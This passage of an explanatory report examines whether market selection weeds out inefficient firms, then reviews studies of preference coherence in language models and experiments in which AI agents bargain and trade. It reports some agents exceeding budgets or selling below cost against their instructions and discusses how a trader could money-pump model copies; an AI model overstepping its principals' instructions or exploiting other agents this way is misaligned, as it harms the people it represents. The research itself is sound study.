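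## Whether selection removes inefficient organizations

Competition from Brazil made Minnesota's iron mines improve but closed hardly any of them. Economists, however, have often relied on replacement, the other half of premise 4. Even if no firm reforms itself, wasteful firms may fail and lose their customers to efficient ones. This could also remove firms that waste money because their preferences conflict.

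### Survivors who never planned to survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict which firms will survive without assuming that any of them maximizes profit. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road had gas stations, so before long only the travelers on that road were still moving. They had picked the right road by luck, though they may look like good planners.

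Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm will prosper if its behavior is consistent with "rational and informed maximization of returns", even if that behavior comes from habit or chance. Otherwise, he wrote, it will shrink and can survive only if outsiders keep putting money into it. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, however managers actually make decisions.

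*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that Alchian's argument implies only that survivors will be better than their rivals, and they may still not be very good. Alchian compared business to a race, where the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm needs to make a profit to survive, but not the largest profit possible.

He also warned against inferring too much from long survival. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a hundred years is not evidence of good management unless we know how many similar companies started out and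 what risks they took.

### What the argument needs

The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral thesis, which he finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that his models made the conclusion depend on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. His critique and the research that followed point to four requirements:

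1. Firms keep their habits. If a firm grows because of a good pricing rule and then drops the rule, its growth doesn't spread the rule.
2. Firms vary enough that at least one already behaves in the best way.
3. Firms that behave better grow faster.
4. Conditions stay steady for long enough that the same behavior keeps winning.

Of the requirements, real companies probably come closest to meeting the one about habits. Winter says that large companies mostly set prices and output by standard operating procedures, without working out the best choice each time. But they can keep bad habits for as long as good ones. Variety among companies is less certain. When Inland Steel opened its new mine in Minnesota with the same union contract as everyone else, customers had no local mine with better work rules to switch to.

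Conditions also change. A chair maker that keeps large stocks may earn more than its rivals when demand is strong and less when it is weak. If good and bad years alternate, firms with large stocks and firms with small ones may never drive each other out. Firms can also cause such changes, because a successful firm that expands will push down the price of what it sells.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, tested the requirement about growth with a mathematical model. In one version, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. A firm that maximizes profit drives out one that consistently earns a lower return if their owners are equally patient, but it may lose if its owner is less patient. The model multiplies each firm's return by its owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner values spending next year compared with spending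 now. Suppose one firm turns $1 into $1.10 each year and its owner has a discount factor of 0.90, while another turns $1 into $1.08 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. The products are 0.99 and 1.026, so the less profitable firm eventually takes over if this continues, because its owner reinvests more.

In another version, firms can raise money from investors. If every investor has accurate expectations, nobody funds the worse firms, so selection has nothing to remove. If some investors are wrong, they may keep funding badly run firms. Blume and Easley give examples in which these investors grow richer and the firms they support never disappear. This is a private version of the soft budget constraint, and it falls within Friedman's exception for firms that receive outside resources.

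Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that when firms are large enough to affect prices, profit maximizers can also lose to firms that are willing to give up some profit. Suppose two mills with no costs sell flour at a price per ton, in dollars, equal to 120 minus the total number of tons they sell. If each sells 40 tons, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600. Neither could earn more by changing its own output. If one mill sells 50 tons instead, the price falls to $30, so it earns $1,500 and its rival earns $1,200. The mill has given up $100 to cost its rival $400, which may be worth doing if only the richer mill will survive.

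Hodgson (1994) writes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique never became as well known as the article it criticized. In 1971, Winter published a model in which firms keep their methods while things go well and look for better ones when things go badly, much as Cyert and March had described. In the model, competition tends to push firms towards better performance. Salter and McKelvey (2016) report in *Evolutionary analysis of innovation and entrepreneurship* that other researchers cited the 1971 paper as proof of Friedman's claim, although Winter had meant it as the beginning of an alternative.

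### Why reliable organizations are hard to change

Sociologists who study organizational ecology follow whole populations of organizations, such as all the breweries in a country, somewhat as biologists follow populations of animals. They ask what makes some organizations more likely to die than others. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who helped found the field in the 1970s, thought that existing organizations find it hard to change, so populations change largely because new organizations replace old ones.

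Hannan and Freeman (1984) argued that selection favors organizations that are hard to change. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organizations that are reliable, meaning they deliver much the same thing every time, and accountable, meaning they can explain how they made their decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a medical provider that can show its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. An organization can do this only if it works in much the same way every day, so it writes down its goals and standardizes its routines, which also makes it harder to reorganize.

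Hannan and Freeman defined structural inertia relative to the environment. An organization has high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. A company that takes three years to redesign its products might do well in iron ore but fail in fashion, where conditions change faster.

Reliability and efficiency can conflict. If one courier charges $10 and always delivers in three days, and another charges $8 and takes anywhere from one day to nine, many customers will pay the extra $2. The cheaper courier may use less fuel and labor per parcel and still go out of business.

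Changing an organization's core, such as its main goals or technology, can also threaten its survival. New organizations tend to die at higher rates than old ones, which sociologists call the liability of newness. Members of a new organization are still learning their jobs, and the organization has few loyal customers or suppliers. Hannan and Freeman thought that a major reorganization brings some of these problems back. In a later formal version of the theory, *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) prove that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations join. The effect is stronger when an organization's parts depend on each other intricately and its structure is hard to understand, because one change can then force many unplanned ones. The theorem applies to real organizations only as far as the model's assumptions do.

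If the theory is right, some conflicts are not worth fixing. Suppose a company worth $10 million loses $10,000 a year because two departments work against each other. At an interest rate of 5%, ending the loss is worth $200,000. If ending it requires a reorganization with a 5% chance of destroying the company, the expected cost is $500,000. A sensible owner would leave the departments alone, and rivals that tried the same reorganization would fail more often than this company.

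### How long a large reserve lasts

Daniel Levinthal's *Random Walks and Organizational Mortality* (1991) offers a simpler explanation of why old organizations survive. In his model, an organization's capital rises and falls unpredictably from year to year, and the organization dies when its capital reaches zero. A better organization gains more on average, but its survival also depends on luck and its starting capital.

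Suppose a firm's yearly result has a standard deviation of $100,000, so that swings of about that size are normal, and that its capital can run out at any time of year. The chance that it closes depends on its starting capital and on how much it gains or loses in an average year:

| Starting capital | Average year | Closed within 10 years | Closed within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | loses $20,000 | 88% | 99% |
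| $100,000 | gains $20,000 | 59% | 66% |
| $1 million | loses $20,000 | 1% | 63% |
| $1 million | gains $20,000 | under 0.1% | 1% |

The rich firm that loses money is far more likely to survive ten years than the poor firm that makes money. The rich firm lasts 50 years on average, its $1 million divided by its average annual loss of $20,000. After a decade, selection would therefore have removed most of the poor profitable firms and almost none of the rich unprofitable ones.

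The large firm is safe only because its average loss and the variation in its results are similar in dollars to the small firm's. If it lost $200,000 in an average year and its results had a standard deviation of $1 million, its chance of closing within ten years would be 88%, the same as for the small firm that loses money. Capital therefore protects a firm from losses that don't grow with its size.

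In the model, older firms also close less often, even if nobody in them has learned anything. Of the small firms that gain $20,000 in an average year, 52% close within five years. Only about 14% of the survivors close in the next five, because most of them had early luck and now have more capital. A low closure rate among old firms is therefore weak evidence that selection has left only the well-run ones.

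### Which firms close in practice

Some firms close while they still have money, and others stay open even though their owners could do better elsewhere. Javier Gimeno and three colleagues studied 1,547 founders of new American businesses in *Survival of the Fittest?* (1997). They proposed that each owner has a performance threshold and closes the business when it falls below that threshold. The threshold depends on what the owner could earn elsewhere, how much they enjoy running the business, and how hard it would be to change occupations. The data strongly supported this model, and the researchers concluded that firms whose owners have low thresholds may survive despite comparatively poor performance.

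For example, a bookseller who could earn $50,000 a year in another job might value running the shop at $15,000 a year and avoiding the trouble of switching at $8,000. She will stay open as long as the shop brings in at least $27,000. A software consultant who could earn $90,000 elsewhere, and doesn't especially love the work, might close a business that brings in $70,000. If the shop makes $30,000, it survives even though it makes less than half as much as the business that closed. Both owners may have coherent preferences, but a business that loses $2,000 a year through its owner's inconsistent decisions could survive in the same way, as long as the owner was happy to live on what was left.

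Customers also keep some inefficient firms going. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on each producer's output and prices. Most earlier researchers had only revenue data, which makes it easy to mistake high prices for high productivity. Suppose one concrete plant makes 12 tons per hour of work and sells them at $50 a ton, while another makes 10 tons and charges $66. The first plant makes 20% more concrete per hour, but the second brings in 10% more revenue. Its customers may pay more because it is closer to them.

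Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand each affect which producers survive. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so earlier studies based on revenue mixed the two effects and understated both. This gives Friedman some support, because efficiency does more to keep a firm alive than those studies suggested. In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) also found that young producers charge less than established ones, so new firms are more productive than their revenue suggests. But markets select for profitability, which depends on both efficiency and demand, so a producer with strong demand can survive despite some inefficiency.

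Selection also seems to have slowed in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, examined why jobs now move between American businesses less than they used to. They found that businesses' employment had come to adjust less strongly to their productivity. The shocks that make some businesses more productive than others had grown more varied, so the decline was not a result of businesses becoming more alike and leaving less for selection to act on.

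In the 2018 version of their study, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues estimate that the response of jobs to productivity at young high-tech firms after 2000 was about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and two-thirds in the economy as a whole. If a productive firm used to grow 4 percentage points a year faster than its rival, halving the response would cut that lead to 2 points, and the firm would need about 35 years instead of 17 to double in size relative to the rival. These studies suggest that better firms now take longer to displace worse ones, and Decker and colleagues find some evidence that this has held back productivity in the whole economy. Because the studies measure how jobs respond to productivity, they don't show that inefficient firms have stopped closing.

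### Traits that cost too little to matter

Selection acts on whole firms, so a harmful trait can spread if it belongs to a firm that is good at something else. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* says that such traits "hitchhike", a term borrowed from biology. A retailer with an excellent delivery network may open a hundred new branches, each with the same conflict between its sales and finance departments. The conflict becomes more common even though it costs every branch money.

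The same article describes several ways in which weak firms can outlast strong ones. William Barnett theorized that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so they can survive without being good competitors, while small organizations lack this protection and must be strong to survive. He predicted that large survivors would put less competitive pressure on their rivals, and his data supported this. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, competing populations took a very long time to stabilize, and weaker strategies often persisted if they became established early enough.

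In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, selection can even end up working against the most skilled firms. Performance in the model depends on skill and on luck, which tends to persist from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from luck. This outcome, the reverse of Friedman's prediction, depends on those assumptions about luck. If luck were mild and independent from year to year, skill would gradually show in the results.

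How quickly selection removes an inefficient trait depends on how much the trait costs. Suppose a conflict in a firm's preferences costs it 0.1% of its capital a year, and luck makes each firm's annual growth vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After ten years, the firm has a 49.6% chance of being larger than an otherwise identical rival without the conflict. Luck averages out across thousands of firms, but the conflicted firms as a group would still take almost 700 years to halve in size relative to the others. Markets and firms' habits rarely stay the same for that long. If the conflict cost 5% a year, the group would halve in about 14 years, and a single conflicted firm would have only a 29% chance of being larger than its rival after ten.

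A small cost also makes little difference to which firms go bankrupt. In Levinthal's model, a firm that gains money on average may never close. With starting capital $k$, an average yearly gain of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance that it eventually does is

$$P(\text{closure}) = e^{-2\mu k/\sigma^2}$$

For the small firm that starts with $100,000 and gains $20,000 in an average year, the chance of failure is 67.0%. If conflicting preferences cost it $1,000 a year, or 5% of its average profit, the chance rises to 68.4%. About $5,300 more in starting capital would bring it back down to 67.0%, so a firm with conflicting preferences and slightly more capital is as likely to stay in business as one with perfectly coherent preferences.

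## How coherent current AI systems are

Researchers can ask a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, to choose among the same three plans a thousand times. They can ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. In this research, a model's preferences are just the patterns in what it chooses. Nobody can make a company repeat a choice this many times, which is one reason we know so little about whether companies' preferences form cycles.

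Researchers have tested for coherence in four different ways:

| What they look for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| No cycles | The model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Fit to one utility function | No single set of scores predicts its choices well |
| Agreement of stated amounts | It values two hotel rooms $60 apart but would pay $100 to swap one for the other |
| Stability across repeated runs | It answers the same question differently each time |

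A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The fruit agent, for example, has cyclic preferences, but they are stable because it makes the same three swaps every time.

### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets.

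The researchers also looked for a utility function that would predict each model's choices. To allow for some inconsistency, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance around it. The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here *d* is the average utility of *x* minus that of *y*, *s* is the square root of the sum of their variances, and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* averages 2, *y* averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at its expected utility.

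So far, this is what Omohundro and Yudkowsky would expect of more capable systems. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, even the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. Larger models also discounted future money less consistently. Their choices between $1,000 now and more later increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. An agent with this pattern may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, then change its mind when the $1,000 becomes available. Such an agent resembles Laibson's naive consumer, and a test for cycles among outcomes would not detect the reversal.

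A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it chooses when it has to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks included answering questions from Quora and doing work from various occupations. Preference cycles were again rarer in more capable models.

### Value ladders

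In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, and that coherent preferences should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations of each, making a ladder of seven outcomes from worst to best. For example, a ladder about owning a generator could run from a very poor generator to an excellent one.

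The test compares every rung of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the generator improves, a model should choose it over any given statement at least as often as before. The model passes for that ladder and statement only if how often it chooses the generator never falls from one rung to the next.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
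| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning, in which the model works through the question in writing before it answers, helped every GPT-5.4 model, and the smallest one with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Size helped much less, since GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than size. The evidence comes mostly from one family of models, though, and reasoning made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

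When the models had to choose between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the higher, better one 97.3% of the time on average. Their failures therefore contradict their own direct comparisons.

But a model can fail without its preferences forming a cycle. It fails if it chooses one generator over a statement in 10 of 20 trials and a better generator over the same statement in only 9. Its preferences would form a cycle only if, in most trials, it chose the worse generator over the statement and the statement over the better generator. Each ladder also has six steps at which the model can slip. If slips are independent, GPT-5.4-Mini's score of 74.3% implies a slip at about 5% of steps, and GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% implies one at about 8.5%.

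The test can also be too easy. A model that always chooses the generator, however bad it is, will pass because its share never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend across the rungs in only 58% of cases, the lowest of any model in the study.

### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank options without any cycle and still price them inconsistently. Suppose an AI agent that books hotels values room A at $300 and room B at $360, but would pay $100 to swap A for B. A trader could sell the agent A for $300, charge it $100 to swap A for B, and buy B back for $360. The agent would end up with no room and $40 less, although it preferred B to A throughout.

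In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches like this in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a user's tastes and asked for the most the user would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. Separately, they showed the model two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. They asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

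| Model | Swap price didn't match the separate values | The two methods favored opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Most of the mismatches affected the amount rather than which offer the model preferred. This is partly why a model can do well on tests for cycles and badly on this one. The typical gap between a model's answers and the best-fitting set of values was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

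The models were judging what a user would pay, so their answers may reflect poor guesses about the user rather than conflicting preferences of their own. The distinction would matter little to a user whose agent traded on those guesses. People are also inconsistent about what they would pay, but Ford and colleagues did not test them, so the study does not show that the models are less consistent than people.

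### Menus and decoys

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, the models always favored it. Their choices among three portfolios were consistent at least 95% of the time for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 85.7%.

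The order of the options affected the models' choices when the options were otherwise similar. When two portfolios were identical, many models almost always chose the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both also changed how strongly a model favored one of the original two. The average score corresponds to the odds between the original two changing by a factor of about 15 in Gemma 4 31B, the most sensitive model, and by about 17% in Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive.

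Buchanan and Foster point out that choosing between identical portfolios by their position in a list costs nothing. Choosing the worse of two nearly identical portfolios costs little, like the near-rational choices Akerlof and Yellen describe. But small mistakes could add up if someone exploited them. Suppose a model picks whichever portfolio is listed first when their returns differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A salesperson who always listed a slightly worse replacement first could bring the model's return down from 7% to 6% in 20 swaps, although the model would never accept that drop in a single swap.

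The tests for cycles would miss this because they correct for position. Mazeika and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This is a sensible way to measure a model's average preferences, but a real trader needs to show the options in only one order.

### Different answers on different runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in another sense. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one run to the next:

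$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 14, its squared error is 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its squared error is still 16, but its average output is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

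Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, and found that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This partly reflects difficulty, since models take longer over harder questions. But error-incoherence was also higher in longer attempts at the same question, even though these were about as accurate as shorter ones. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

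A model's error-incoherence can rise even as its total error falls. If its squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 3, its error falls from 10 to 4, but its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

Error-incoherence is also different from having conflicting preferences. Hägele and colleagues measured answers against a correct target, which preferences need not have. An agent that wants only to win at chess has coherent preferences even if it blunders differently in every game. The fruit agent has conflicting preferences but no variance. This difference in measures helps to explain why reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent on the value ladders, while longer reasoning was associated with higher error-incoherence. The comparisons also differ. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in most of them.

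### Can next-word prediction produce coherent choices?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models will have cycles however large they become. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word and uses these probabilities to choose its answer. Goldstein imagines a model whose answers reflect uncertainty about how to rank three actions:

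| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.6, because A comes ahead of B in the rankings with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. It also gives B a probability of 0.6 against C, and C 0.6 against A. If it always gives the most likely answer, its preferences form a cycle, like the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol. If it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, three separate answers will form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

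The argument depends on how the model spreads its probability across possible rankings. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a model that gives the most likely answer will follow that ranking in every comparison, so its preferences will have no cycles. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain, because spreading their probability is the best way to predict the text they learn from. But developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. Goldstein treats this as irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities for the next word. It does, but reinforcement learning can concentrate those probabilities on one answer, and training a model to complete tasks does less to make it reproduce the variety of human opinion.

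There is some evidence for Goldstein's mechanism. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to make choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model with one ranking and some random noise chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

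A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted these choices better than a single ranking. But for Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for everything except the jokes. The models also broke the rule on questions of fact, so some of this inconsistency has nothing to do with values. Chawla and colleagues' results therefore make Goldstein's picture plausible for some models and topics, but they don't show that it holds for all of them.

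The models with few or no cycles are harder for Goldstein to explain. Four of Buchanan and Foster's models had no cycles among the portfolios tested, even though each question came in a separate conversation, where Goldstein expects incoherence. *AI Revealed Preferences*, which Goldstein co-authored, found fewer cycles in more capable models.

In a strict sense, the title of Goldstein's paper may still be right. A model whose answers vary at random but follow its usual ranking 99% of the time will produce a cycle in about 1% of sets of three options. But the argument about AI depends on how much a model loses, and it may lose very little from a rare cycle. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. If the system completed a three-cent cycle in 1% of a million attempts, it would lose $300.

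Goldstein also accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. AI agents often keep a record of what they have done, so an agent that sees it has just paid to give up an apple can refuse to pay to get it back. Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps needs the same kind of memory. But a trader could offer each swap to a different copy of the same model, and unless the copies share their records, none of them will notice that their owner is paying for a series of swaps that ends where it began.

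### What the tests say about persistence

The tests give conflicting results about scale partly because they compare different models. Mazeika and colleagues' sample ranged from small, weak models to some of the strongest of early 2025, while most of the models on the value ladders were already quite capable. Coherence may rise quickly as models become competent and then level off, at least on stricter tests. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be more or less coherent.

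Developers have also sold many of the models that failed these tests, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can be quite inconsistent and still succeed commercially. But none of the studies measured what the inconsistency cost anyone. The models chose between descriptions, tasks or imaginary portfolios with no money at stake, so we can't calculate a loss share or a money pump index from their answers. A cycle in 1% of comparisons could be harmless or ruinous, depending on how often someone offers trades that exploit it and how large those trades are.

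The decline in cycles fits the prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent, but money pumps didn't cause it, because these models had no resources to lose. Coherence may instead be a by-product of whatever makes a model more capable. If so, giving an AI agent plenty of money would do little to preserve its cycles.

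## AI agents trading with other AI agents

The models in those tests had nothing to lose, because nobody was trading with them. People have since given AI agents money and let them bargain with one another. Premise 2 needs someone who actually profits from another agent's conflicting preferences, and one of these agents could do that. An AI might meet Bales's conditions for an exploiter more easily than a person would, if only because it can haggle all day at little cost. In the experiments so far, many agents have lost money to one another, but mostly for reasons other than conflicting preferences.

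### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small classified-ads market that the AI company ran for 69 of its staff in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The staff later exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

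The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic compared the models on the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The average differences may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, since it may also have found better opportunities to trade.

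Haiku could get a lower price than Opus even with coherent preferences. In one market, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. In another, Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65. If the owner would have accepted $30, both sales left them better off, though Haiku got them a smaller share of the gain. A money pump, by contrast, leaves its victim worse off than if it had never traded.

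Someone whose agent made five deals, each $2.50 worse than it could have been, would have lost $12.50, an eighth of the $100 budget. The staff don't seem to have noticed losses like this. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. So the people who got worse deals had no sign that anything needed correcting, which is a problem for premise 4. If people miss losses this large, they are unlikely to notice an agent losing a few cents through a preference cycle.

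The agents also represented colleagues, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. In the oddest purchase, which involved no trickery, an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, probably because the short interview hadn't covered it.

### Weak bargainers and careless buyers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of cars, electronics and property, using real retail prices. The seller knew the wholesale cost and tried to keep the price high. The buyer had a budget and instructions to pay as little as possible. They tested nine models, and took DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. Then they replaced one side with a weaker model and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed:

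| Weaker model | Price when it was the buyer | Price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% higher | about 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2% higher | about 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 1% higher | about 7% lower |

Because these are percentages of the price, a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. If a car costs a dealer $16,000 and normally sells for $20,000, selling it for 14% less cuts the profit from $4,000 to $1,200. This is still weak bargaining rather than incoherent preferences, since each seller pursued a single, consistent aim, but did so badly.

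Some agents also accepted deals that their instructions told them to reject. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget about 12% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost about 8% of the time as a seller. For most of the stronger models, both rates were under 3%. A seller that sold at a loss when it could have walked away without one made a dominated choice, but it probably did so because it failed to follow an instruction or to compare two numbers.

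Buyers with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept any price they could afford instead of pushing for a better one. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across the range of budgets. Part of that is arithmetic, because a buyer who has less than the retail price can only buy at a discount. But some buyers with 20% more than the retail price paid more than retail, often after telling the seller their budget. The product and the instructions were the same, so the buyer's larger budget raised the price. In the loss-share model, this loss grows with wealth, so abundance doesn't protect against it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way, so the problem may disappear in better models.

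Buyers also stopped looking too early in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market that Microsoft built. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, whose own agents replied with offers. Every model favored the first offer to arrive, picking it between 60% and 100% of the time, and few ever picked the third. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but in the full market, agents did worse when they had more to choose from. Showing them 100 search results instead of 3 reduced what customers gained from their purchases by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking early offers is partly to blame. A business could exploit such a customer by replying fast and charging a lot, even if the customer's preferences contained no cycle.

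### Knowing what the other side wants

Bales's exploiter has to know its victim's preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave some agents that knowledge. Two agents running Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car deal, such as the price, the warranty and the color. Each had its own utility function, so its assigned preferences were coherent by construction. In some trials, one or both agents also got a ranked list of the other's priorities. Scores run from 0, which is as bad as walking away, to 1, which is the best possible deal.

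| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Only the buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Only the seller | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse, though the seller's drop is small enough to be chance. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they understood the list. Sellers used it to please the buyer, giving up the car model or interior they preferred and getting almost nothing on the price in return. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side was supposed to care about price. Many of the agreements were also worse for both sides than another deal they could have made.

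Cosentino's team then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The deals became no more efficient, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%.

An agent that can't use a list of priorities to get a better deal on one car is unlikely to plan a three-step cycle of trades and price each step so that the victim accepts. It would have the knowledge an exploiter needs but not the ability. Newer models may well be better at this, and an exploiter doesn't have to be a language model.

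de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested programs built specifically to negotiate. In their simulated freight market, shippers and carriers bargain over the price of moving goods. Nine language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, took the same roles as three of these programs in the same markets. Compared with the two strongest programs, the models earned significantly less in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly more in none. As carriers, the best program averaged $69 per negotiation above the route's normal price, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged $25 above it and Llama 3.1 8B averaged $113 below. The shippers across the table, which were also simple programs, kept the difference. The losses again came from poor bargaining, and none of the models was close to the strongest of 2026.

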